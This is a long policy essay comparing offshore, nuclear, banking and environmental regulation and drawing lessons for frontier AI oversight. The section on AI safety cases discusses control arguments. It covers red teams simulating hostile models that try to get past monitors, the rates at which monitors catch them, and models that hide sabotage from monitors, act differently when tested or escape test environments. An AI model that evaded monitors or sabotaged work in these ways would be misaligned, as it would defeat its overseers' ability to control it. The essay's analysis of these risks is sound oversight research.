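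### American rules before Deepwater Horizon

The United States kept a more prescriptive system offshore. The Minerals Management Service wrote detailed equipment rules and inspected for compliance, and it also collected the government's revenue from oil leases. On April 20, 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers.

Shortly before the blowout, the crew ran a negative-pressure test, which checks whether oil and gas can get into a well. The readings were abnormal, but the crew explained them away and carried on. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that federal rules had neither required the test nor specified how to run or interpret it. The rules covered many pieces of equipment but not this test, which was one of the last chances to discover that the well was leaking.

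The commission recommended adding something like the British safety case. The government instead required operators to write and follow a safety management program and have it audited. This is a management-based duty, and the regulator doesn't have to accept the program before drilling starts. It is hard to say whether a safety case would have prevented the blowout. Even if an accepted safety case had described the test correctly, the same crew might still have misread the test.

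### Did safety cases make the North Sea safer?

HSE's early evaluation looked at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough data. Operators estimated that planned improvements would cut expected deaths across the 13 from 4 a year to 1.19, with three old platforms accounting for 82% of the reduction. HSE cautioned that other laws, new technology and the shock of Piper Alpha probably also contributed. Researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited Cullen's report. The industry had spent roughly £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on the regulations by the end of 1995.

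No accident in British waters since 1988 has killed nearly as many offshore workers. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If such disasters happened once every 25 years on average, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of going 38 years without one. Rare disasters also distort ordinary accident statistics. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* observed that they had raised the death rate of the North Sea industry, which normally performed well.

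The best-known international comparison comes from the Deepwater Horizon commission. It found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. This makes the old American system hard to defend, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases. The European figure includes Norway, which sets goals for operators without requiring British-style safety cases, and many offshore deaths come from falls and lifting accidents, which are a poor guide to the chance of a blowout.

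The sociologist Charles Woolfson, however, argued that the new safety culture was struggling to take hold because governments cared more about removing burdens on business. From 2004 to 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. All of these installations needed an accepted safety case, so acceptance didn't guarantee that an installation's equipment still matched its safety case.

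### Nuclear safety in Britain and the United States

British and American nuclear regulators differ in a similar way. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires operators to argue in safety cases that their plants are safe, and assesses these cases against broad principles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets more of the technical limits itself. For example, after a loss of coolant, the metal tubes that hold a conventional reactor's fuel must stay below 2,200°F. The difference is one of degree, because American applicants also submit long safety analyses and the NRC has used estimates of accident probability for decades.

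Precise limits help a company that builds a familiar kind of reactor, because it knows what it has to achieve. They are less helpful for new designs. A reactor that dissolves its fuel in molten salt has no metal tubes, so its developer has to ask for an exemption or an alternative rule. Congress told the NRC in 2019 to create a licensing route that would suit any technology. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a much broader rewrite of the NRC's rules. The final versions are due by November 2026 and must allow no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors.

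Britain is trying to reduce the cost of nuclear regulation. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* called the country the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and blamed this partly on regulation. The government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), gives the example of expensive upgrades that it says have no health benefit, which regulators impose because they are guided by the Office for Nuclear Regulation's target for public exposure to radiation from nuclear sites. The target is 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

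The review also recommends replacing the test of gross disproportion with one of simple proportion. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a judge who called "gross" "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. In the platform example, dropping the bias toward safety could cut the spending limit from £11.3 million to about £1.1 million. The government has promised to define gross disproportion in law for the nuclear industry, and said it would finalize any changes by the end of 2026.

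Flexible standards can drift toward excessive caution as well as leniency. A British nuclear inspector who accepts too much risk may face a public inquiry, while the cost of too much caution is spread over everyone's electricity bills. An AI regulator might start out biased toward leniency instead, because the companies it oversees are racing one another and none of their products has yet caused a disaster like Piper Alpha.

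### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The most damaging evidence against safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified this danger.

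*The Nimrod Review*, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish." BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading it properly. Almost everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because of its good record over more than 30 years, so they set out to document its safety instead of looking for reasons to doubt it.

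The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this weakness is inherent in the method, because staff asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The long document they produce can then increase confidence in the system without making it safer.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases" and make them short, readable and the work of people who operate the equipment. Seventeen years later, the British government still had to give much the same advice in its nuclear plan: safety cases should be concise, and consultants should not write them "to tick boxes for regulators."

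A better defense is to require that someone outside the project be able to reject the operator's safety argument. The Ministry of Defence was both the Nimrod's customer and the judge of its safety, and it had a schedule to keep. HSE has no stake in a platform's output. According to HSE's evaluation, companies also do more thorough work when they know a regulator will probe it. One manager told the researchers that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles."

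Detailed rules don't prevent empty paperwork either. American regulators approved a BP spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which don't live there, among the local wildlife. Safety cases should be compared with whatever would replace them, and for frontier AI there are few tested rules that could.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. One group of researchers wants developers to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds, as nuclear operators do. Mark and Scher describe an approval system in which the developer would make its case before development begins. It would have no finished model to test, so its case could mainly cover security and containment. A second case before release would have to address what the model can do.

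Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sorted the possible arguments into four types.

| Argument | Claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries | Fails once the model becomes capable enough |
| Control | Outside safeguards would stop the model if it tried | The model may find a way past them that testers missed |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but won't try | Good behavior in tests may not continue outside them |
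| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the model safe | Someone must first show that the adviser deserves trust |

The inability argument is the easiest to support. In 2024, researchers published a template for applying it to cyberattacks. Developers test a model on tasks that are easier than a real attack, and if it fails, they conclude that it probably can't carry out the attack. But this argument applies to fewer and fewer models. OpenAI can hardly use it for GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

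In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a control case for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside a company and might try to steal data. A red team acts as a hostile model and tries to get past the safeguards, so the developer does not need to know whether the real model is hostile. The developer must still show that the red team is at least as good at stealing data as the model would be, and that the safeguards will work as well in ordinary use as in the test.

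Suppose the red team makes 500 attempts and a monitor catches 495. If the developer shuts the model down the first time it is caught, a hostile model has about a 1% chance of succeeding. That may be acceptable for ordinary business data, but not if success could lead to thousands of deaths. To claim a lower risk, the developer must also argue that the model probably isn't hostile. The overall risk is 1 in 100,000 if the chance that the model is hostile is 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 500 if that chance is 1 in 5. Developers cannot determine with existing tests which of these is closer to the truth.

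Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report, one of the few published safety arguments about a real model, concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. Anthropic combined evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, that it would struggle to hide complicated sabotage, and that the company's monitoring would catch some attempts. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion. But "very low" was a judgment and can't be used in the formula for the oil platform. Combining arguments also helps only if they don't fail together, and a model that can hide its goals from testers might also be able to hide sabotage from monitors.

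Oil companies' risk estimates are also uncertain, but the companies can draw on records of leaks, fires and equipment failures from many platforms. Even so, Barrell warned that such calculations could not replace engineering judgment. HSE makes most of its decisions by comparing a company's precautions with established good practice. AI has little established practice to compare with, and HSE warns in its guidance that a precaution that every company takes may still not be good enough. This warning applies to the widespread practice of relying on one AI system to monitor another.

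A regulator could still ask for safety cases on narrower questions. Nuclear engineers try to design plants so that no single failure disables an essential safety function, a rule they can apply without knowing the exact probability of a meltdown. In the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, safety depended on the environment being sealed. A safety case would have needed evidence that it was sealed and an explanation of what would stop the models if it wasn't. An outside engineer could have spent a few days looking for a route to the internet and rejected the case if they found one.

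## Banking: broad principles and banks' own risk models

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's bank regulator set broad goals, much as the country's offshore safety regulator did, but it seldom required banks to argue that their business was safe. From 2007, large banks in many countries could also use their own risk models to calculate how much capital the rules required them to hold against losses. AI developers do something similar when they evaluate their own AI systems, except that researchers can compare the banks' predictions with what happened.

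### Principles on paper, supervision in practice

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated most of Britain's financial industry from 2001 to 2013. Its rulebook began with 11 principles, one of which required firms to treat their customers fairly. Several thousand pages of detailed rules followed, partly because EU law required them. The term "principles-based" is therefore a more accurate description of the FSA's intended approach than of its rulebook.

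*The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) sets out the FSA's reasons for favouring principles over detailed rules. Detailed rules had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable products, and quickly became outdated. Senior managers could understand a principle more easily than a mass of rules, and were less likely to obey its letter while ignoring its purpose. The FSA also had a political reason, since London was competing with New York for business.

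Day-to-day supervision followed from a belief that markets correct themselves and that managers understand their own risks best. The FSA's *Turner Review* (March 2009) explains that supervisors mostly checked a bank's organization, systems and reporting procedures, and rarely challenged its strategy. A supervisor might therefore confirm that a bank had a risk committee without asking what would happen if the bank could no longer borrow. When a bank proposed someone for an important risk job, the FSA looked for past misconduct and paid little attention to technical skill.

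### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets instead of on savers' deposits. Those markets froze in August 2007. In September the Bank of England had to lend it money, and customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank in more than a century. The government nationalized it early in 2008.

The FSA's internal auditors then examined how their colleagues had supervised Northern Rock. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reported that supervisors held eight meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 9, 2007. There were none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Of those seven, five were on the same day and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same months of 2007.

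Until February 2007, the FSA assigned Northern Rock to teams that mainly supervised insurers, under three successive heads of department. Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without a program for reducing its risks. Supervisors didn't have to give the FSA's review panels any developed financial analysis, so a panel could easily miss how unusual the bank's funding was. About 18 months before the run, one panel decided that Northern Rock deserved the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

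The FSA could have acted under its principles. One of them required firms to have adequate financial resources, and a supervisor could have argued that funding that might disappear within weeks was inadequate. But the supervisors hardly met the bank, so they were unlikely to make that argument.

The FSA's board continued to support principles-based regulation. In the press release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, it also said that acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome for Northern Rock. This claim served the FSA's interests but may be true, because by 2007 the bank could not have replaced its funding quickly.

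More supervisors would not necessarily have helped either. The FSA noted that one US agency kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank of Citibank's size, yet American supervision had done no better at preventing bank failures. Canada had relatively few supervisors per bank but came through the crisis well, which the review credited to other factors, including mortgage rules and a simple limit on banks' borrowing. The review also praised Spain, but Spanish banks needed a European rescue in 2012.

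### When principles work

Black (2008) argues in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that, for principles to work, regulators and firms must trust each other and talk often. The regulator must also state its goals clearly and enforce them predictably, and firms must want to do more than the minimum.

Frequent contact matters because it leads people to interpret vague words the same way. London's junior stock market, AIM, had no written rule on what proportion of its shares a company must offer to the public, but everyone involved knew that the exchange expected at least 10%. A newcomer might not know this, and such an unwritten rule can be as rigid as a written one. OpenAI and its critics had no such common understanding when they disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex.

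Principles are hard to enforce well. If a regulator punishes every honest misreading, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, but if it never punishes anyone, they will stop taking the principles seriously. Principles also work poorly against a company that doesn't want to comply. An inspector can point to a rule that fire doors must be a certain size, but a company can argue for months about what "a safe system of work" requires.

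Uncertainty about what a principle requires can lead firms to treat compliance as a calculated risk and stop considering what the principle is for. Black describes consultants advising firms to decide how much risk of breaking the rules they were prepared to run, given the likely consequences of getting caught.

The difficulty with Black's account is that trust has to exist before principles can work, although working with principles may strengthen it. A regulator can't create trust by rewriting the rulebook. But it can supervise a principle closely, as the FSA did with fairness to customers. The FSA required retail firms to show that they treated customers fairly at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with complaints, and to test their sales staff with mystery shoppers. When some firms offered surveys showing that customers were satisfied, the FSA objected that customers might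 be happy with an unsuitable product because they couldn't judge it.

Black concludes that the FSA's problem was arguably that it wasn't principles-based enough, because it didn't examine banks' financial soundness in the same way. One explanation is that politicians had reason to protect customers, who vote, but feared that closer supervision of soundness would drive the big banks' international business to New York. Close supervision of fairness also had failures. British banks later paid more than £38 billion in compensation for mis-selling loan insurance, some of it sold while this initiative was under way.

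### How Basel II let banks set their own requirements

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets minimum capital standards, which governments then write into law.

Under the first standard, Basel I, a bank multiplied each asset by a fixed risk weight and needed capital equal to 8% of the total. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €100 loan required €8 of capital whether the borrower was financially sound or close to bankruptcy. Riskier borrowers pay more interest, so this gave banks a reason to prefer them.

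Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could keep roughly the old method, now called the standard approach, or use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula set by the regulators turned this probability into a risk weight, so a lower estimate meant the bank had to hold less capital. In the advanced version, banks also estimated other inputs, such as how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted.

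German supervisors had to approve a bank's risk model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Every year the bank had to compare the model's predictions with actual defaults and correct the model if they didn't match. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which made them hard for any supervisor to understand.

In Britain, the FSA devoted so many of its skilled staff to Basel II that it paid too little attention to whether banks could keep funding themselves. It approved Northern Rock's models in June 2007. The bank expected to need less capital, so it raised its dividend by about 30% in July, seven weeks before the run.

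### Loans that were riskier than the models said

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's records of every large loan in the country to check banks' own risk models. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 had chosen to use their own models. These were mostly the largest banks, and they made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others still under the standard approach. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under its own models affected its capital requirement.

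| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Under the banks' own models | Still under the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |

The loans that the banks called safer defaulted more often. If the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

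The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks were predicting the same event, but the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced those requirements by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%.

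The recession can't easily explain this, because the models still predicted too few defaults in 2012, after Germany had recovered. The models weren't technically poor either, since they identified which borrowers would default better than the others did. The banks also charged these borrowers more interest, which suggests the banks knew about the risk. The underestimates were larger where a bank had more to gain, for instance because it had little capital to spare.

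The banks didn't lower their risk estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new approach, and the bias was worst in loans they made after the reform, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were simply lying. Behn and colleagues compare this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They say their study is not about outright fraud, and they don't assess whether benefits such as extra lending outweighed the lost capital.

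The yearly checks probably missed the bias partly because it was hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a model covers 500 loans and predicts that 1.8%, or 9 loans, will default. If 13 default, the supervisor may suspect the model, but the bank can reply that even if the model was right, there was about a one-in-eight chance of a year at least that bad. The researchers had more than 50,000 such loans for 2008 alone, too many for this kind of bad luck to explain the gap.

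### A floor under the models

Regulators let banks keep using their own risk models but limited how much the models could reduce required capital. Under the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's models give 50, the bank must use 72.5.

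| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 100 | 8 |
| Bank's models, no floor | 50 | 4 |
| Bank's models with the floor | 72.5 | 5.8 |

The floor is easy to check because the supervisor doesn't need to understand the models. But it catches only large reductions. If accurate models would have given 90 and the bank's estimates are 15% too low, the result is 76.5, and the floor has no effect. It can also penalize a bank whose loans really are very safe, which partly brings back the problem with Basel I.

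Adoption has been slow. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. Even where it is in effect, banks may not yet face the full 72.5%. The EU's rules began in January 2025 but phase the floor in until 2032, according to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*. Britain's rules begin in January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026), and its floor should reach the full level in 2030.

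Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* describes the new capital rules that US regulators proposed in March 2026. A 2010 law already requires large American banks that use their own risk models to also meet the full capital requirement calculated by the standard method, which is stricter than a floor of 72.5% of that requirement.

*Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports an older Basel Committee projection that the floor would determine the capital requirement for almost a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021.

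### Stress tests that supervisors design

A stress test estimates how a bank would cope with a crisis. A bank that chooses which crisis to test may leave out the one that would ruin it. Bradbery (2007), in *FSA Should Have Focused On Northern Rock Tests*, reported the FSA chief executive's view that Northern Rock's own tests didn't allow adequately for a market downturn or a shortage of funding. The FSA's tests had a similar gap. According to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*, its chairman admitted that they had left out a general crisis in credit markets.

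Since the crisis, supervisors have increasingly set the stress-test scenario themselves and given every large bank the same one. The best-known success came in 2009, when the US Federal Reserve tested 19 large banks and told 10 of them to raise about $75 billion in total. It published the results for each bank, and private investors soon supplied most of the money. Investors evidently believed the results, though the government's promise to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it also helped.

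Official tests can also miss the danger a bank faces. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, comfortably passed the European test in July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October. The test measured capital, while Dexia, like Northern Rock, ran short of funding.

A test also becomes less informative if banks can prepare for it too precisely. American banks complained that the Federal Reserve's secret models were unfair, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish them and consult on its scenarios. This would make it easier for banks to challenge mistakes, but also to choose assets that happen to do well in the test. An AI regulator would face the same trade-off in deciding whether to publish its test questions, since developers could train their models on them.

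### Managers who answer for failures

The FSA also began to hold individuals responsible. From October 2008 to January 2010, it interviewed 332 candidates for influential jobs at financial firms and rejected 25, Black reports. It started to act against managers for incompetence as well as dishonesty. In May 2008, it fined the chief executive of a listed company for the first time, imposing a £14,000 penalty on the head of a furniture retailer whose untrained staff sold loan insurance.

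Britain went further in 2016 with the Senior Managers Regime. Each senior banker now has a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can penalize managers who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area of responsibility. This makes it harder for senior bankers to claim that someone else was in charge.

The case closest to AI concerns TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and left many unable to use their accounts. In 2023 regulators fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. An executive who let a cyberattack test begin without evidence that the test environment was sealed would be in a similar position. California's SB 53, by contrast, allows penalties only against the company.

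The evidence that the regime changes behavior is weak. In a 2020 evaluation by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, most firms said the regime had improved conduct, but firms have an obvious incentive to tell their regulator that. Regulators have brought few cases, and it is hard to count the failures that managers prevented because they feared enforcement.

### AI developers that evaluate their own models

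An AI developer has much the same incentive as the German banks to underestimate risk, and more freedom to do so, since it usually chooses the test and the threshold as well. The German results suggest that estimates can be biased without anyone being dishonest. If a team tries three defensible ways to test a model and reports the one with the lowest score, its estimates will tend to be too low even if every number is accurate.

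The comparison with AI fails because banks have better evidence about their risks. Two or three of every hundred German loans defaulted each year, so a few years of records were enough to reveal the bias. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. An AI model may also behave differently if it detects a test, whereas borrowers don't change their behavior when a bank tests its model.

An output floor is also hard to copy, because AI has no standard measure of risk to which the 72.5% could apply. A regulator could require minimum safeguards instead. For example, any model that scored above a certain level on a government hacking test might need a minimum level of protection against theft, whatever its developer's own evaluation found. Some harmless models would then have unnecessary safeguards, just as some safe banks hold more capital than they need.

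The German researchers' method of comparing two banks' estimates for the same company is easier to borrow. A regulator could compare two evaluators' results for the same AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI did a limited version of this in 2025, when they tested each other's models. Regulators could also ask developers to predict how many times an event that is common enough to count, such as an agent escaping a test environment, will happen in the next six months. If a developer predicted five escapes and then reported 80, the regulator would have good reason to doubt its estimates of rarer dangers.

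## Whether strict regulation gives companies a competitive advantage

Britain's bank regulator kept its supervision light partly because London was competing with New York for business. Governments now have a similar worry about losing AI companies. Supporters of strict rules often reply that strictness is an advantage, which can mean four different things.

| Claim | Who would gain | How |
|---|---|---|
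| Strict rules help compliant companies against their rivals | Companies that can meet the rules cheaply | Rivals leave the market or can no longer save money by cutting corners |
| Strict rules help a country's industry against foreign ones | Domestic companies | They solve a problem early and sell the solution abroad |
| Strict rules make a place better to build in | The jurisdiction | Clear rules attract investment and skilled people |
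| Approval works as a mark of quality | Companies whose products pass | Buyers who can't judge quality themselves trust the regulator |

A rule that drives small developers out of business helps the large ones that remain, but it also makes the country a worse place to start a company. Evidence that strict regulation helps large developers can therefore also be evidence that it harms new ones.

### The argument that regulation can pay for itself

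In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that offset some of the cost of complying, or more than all of it. Economists had traditionally assumed that such rules cost companies money. But pollution is often wasted material, so a company that has to pollute less may discover a cheaper way to produce. When regulators made Dow Chemical close some ponds it used to evaporate wastewater, Dow redesigned the process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

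Economists might object that if this was profitable, Dow should have done it without regulation, just as someone would already have picked up a $10 bill lying on the ground. Porter and van der Linde answered that companies miss profitable changes because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. They pointed to a voluntary US government program on energy-efficient lighting. Nearly 80% of the projects paid for themselves within two years, but companies had not carried them out until they joined the program and received advice.

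They also argued that a strict rule can cost a company less, on balance, than a lax one. A company can meet a lax rule by adding a filter to the end of a pipe, which only adds expense, while a strict rule makes it rethink the whole process. For this to happen, the rule has to leave the method to the company, encourage continuous improvement and create as little uncertainty as possible. They expected a country's industry to gain abroad only if other countries later adopted similar standards. US law requires the cleanup of abandoned toxic waste sites, for example, but expertise in this work is worth little to American exporters if no other country requires it.

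Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such savings are special cases and tiny compared with the costs. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they put US spending on pollution control in 1992 at $102 billion and the resulting savings at less than $2 billion. With hundreds of thousands of regulated companies, they said, it would be hard not to find a few that had gained. Dow's own officials told them that environmental protection was still a significant net cost to the company.

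Their reply is convincing about the average company. But Porter and van der Linde were right that industries tend to exaggerate costs before a rule takes effect. For example, paper companies predicted that one rule would cost $16.40 per ton, but it cost $4.00 to $5.50. Such estimates often come from companies that oppose the rule, and they usually don't account for cheaper ways to comply that may be found later.

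### What reviews of the evidence found

Researchers have since split the Porter hypothesis into versions they can test separately. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes three. In the weak version, well-designed regulation causes innovation. In the strong version, this innovation more than covers the cost of the regulation. In the narrow version, flexible rules produce more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

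They found good support for the weak and narrow versions but much less for the strong one. The most complete test they describe surveyed more than 4,000 companies in seven countries. Stricter rules led to more environmental innovation, which improved business results, but not by enough to offset the rules' direct cost. A study of 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec was more favorable. Stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, but gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the loss. Most other studies compared rules and results over too short a period to detect delayed gains.

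Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, found that strict rules can slightly harm trade, employment and productivity in the short run. The rules encourage clean technology, but the benefits don't appear to outweigh the costs for the companies concerned. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect.

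Cohen and Tubb also found that positive effects were more likely for regions and countries than for individual companies. One possible reason is that when a rule closes an inefficient factory, its owner loses money but average productivity in the region or country rises. Comparisons between countries are also harder to interpret, since a country may have strict rules because it is already rich and productive.

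All of this evidence concerns pollution, and the argument applies less well to catastrophic risk from AI. Dow was throwing away chemicals it had paid for, but a developer that protects its model weights from foreign spies, or stops its model from helping someone make a virus, doesn't recover any waste. Some safety work improves the product, and a customer will pay more for an agent that reliably follows instructions and doesn't delete files by mistake. But developers already have a commercial reason to do that work, and regulators are mainly interested in the rest.

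### Europe's regulation and its innovation record

Europe regulates technology more than the United States does and has fewer large technology companies, so critics often blame regulation. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, tested this on 4.7 million European patent applications. They compared patenting before and after three EU initiatives: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018; the European Green Deal on climate, announced in 2019; and the AI Act.

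| Technology | Growth in EU patent applications | Growth in US patent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, around the GDPR | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| Privacy, international patents only | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green technology, around the Green Deal | 20.2% | 3.2% |
| AI, around the proposal of the AI Act | 97.9% | 78.6% |

EU patenting did not fall in green technology, AI or privacy, and in the first two it grew faster than American patenting. For privacy, the comparison depends on which patents are counted. Tomić and Dragičević treat patents with applicants from more than one country, or inventors from at least three, as higher in quality, and by that measure the EU did better than the United States. However, inventors in Paris, Munich and Milan count as coming from three countries, while inventors in Boston, Austin and Seattle count as coming from one, so the measure may partly reflect growing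 cooperation within Europe.

The AI figures are weak evidence of the AI Act's effects. They compare 2016–2020 with 2021 alone, when the Commission had only just proposed the law. The duties on general-purpose models began four years later. Tomić and Dragičević suggest that companies were responding to years of signals that the EU would support and regulate AI, but they accept that they can't separate this effect from that of the EU's heavy spending on the technology.

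They also estimate that strict regulation explains about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each explain far more. But the 2% figure relies on a general OECD index of product market regulation, which doesn't measure data protection or AI law, and the shares for all the factors add up to about 155% because the factors overlap. The study is therefore better evidence that Europe's lag has other large causes than that digital regulation is harmless. Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) reports that Europe's share of global high-tech research spending was already only 22% in 2003, compared with 55% for the United States, long before the GDPR or the AI Act.

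Critics of the AI Act reply that it hasn't helped either. In ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), the management professor Philip Meissner says European developers such as Mistral have progressed "despite the regulation and not because of it." Meissner is more worried about the businesses that might use AI. Only about one in five EU businesses uses it, and in many European companies the discussion about AI starts with lawyers instead of engineers.

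Patent counts also can't show whether strict rules drive talented people away. Tomić and Dragičević report that European companies filed more AI patents with inventors living in the United States than American companies did with inventors living in the EU, and they take this as evidence against a brain drain. But a French researcher who moves to California and joins an American company counts as an American inventor, so the comparison misses the people whose departure most worries European governments.

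In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) reviewed the wider literature for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support from regulators and companies including Amazon and Microsoft. They reject both general deregulation and the idea that regulation naturally produces innovation. They argue that a rule is most likely to help if it corrects a specific market failure and companies have a realistic alternative to what they do now. Carbon prices encouraged innovation partly because wind, solar and electric technology were already improving. Without such alternatives, the prices would have worked mainly as a tax.

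They also describe evidence of an inverted U, in which innovation first rises and then falls as rules get stricter. A very weak rule creates paperwork without changing what companies do, while a stricter one gives them a reason to innovate. Beyond some point, complying costs more than any innovation is worth, and companies give up and leave. A rule that demanded proof that a frontier model could never deceive its developer would be past that point today, because nobody knows how to provide such proof. A government might still want that rule to stop development, but it couldn't also claim that the rule was good for the companies it stopped.

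### Uncertainty about the rules

The evidence on regulatory uncertainty is more consistent. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) concludes that uncertainty about what the rules are, or how officials will apply them, discourages investment across many industries.

A developer can build a data center now for $500 million. A year from now, a legislature will decide whether to restrict the work it is meant for. The data center will earn $800 million if the legislature does not restrict that work and $300 million if it does. The two outcomes are equally likely.

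- If the developer builds now, it can expect to earn $550 million, a profit of $50 million.
- If it waits and builds only after a favorable decision, it has a 50% chance of a $300 million profit. Its expected profit is $150 million, minus whatever a year's delay costs.

The project is worth building today, but waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $100 million. If the developer already knew the stricter rule was coming, it could redesign the data center for other work instead of waiting.

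In the US, for example, companies that introduce the first medical device in a new category spend about a third longer in the approval process than those that follow, but the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. Such uncertainty is a serious drawback of regulating by principles, since a developer may not know for years what "keep weights secure" requires. Officials can reduce it by publishing guidance and treating a company that follows it as compliant, as Meyers and de Streel recommend.

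Attempts to remove regulation can create uncertainty too. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen give the example of President Trump's December 2025 order to challenge state AI laws. A developer now has to comply with those laws while the federal government tries to overturn them and Congress considers replacing them.

### Drug approval: fewer medicines, more trust

Since 1938, American companies have had to show that new drugs are safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

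In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman attributed a marked fall in innovation to the cost of complying with the new requirement. The law saved patients from wasting money on drugs that didn't work, but Peltzman estimated that they lost far more from the useful drugs that never appeared. The net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

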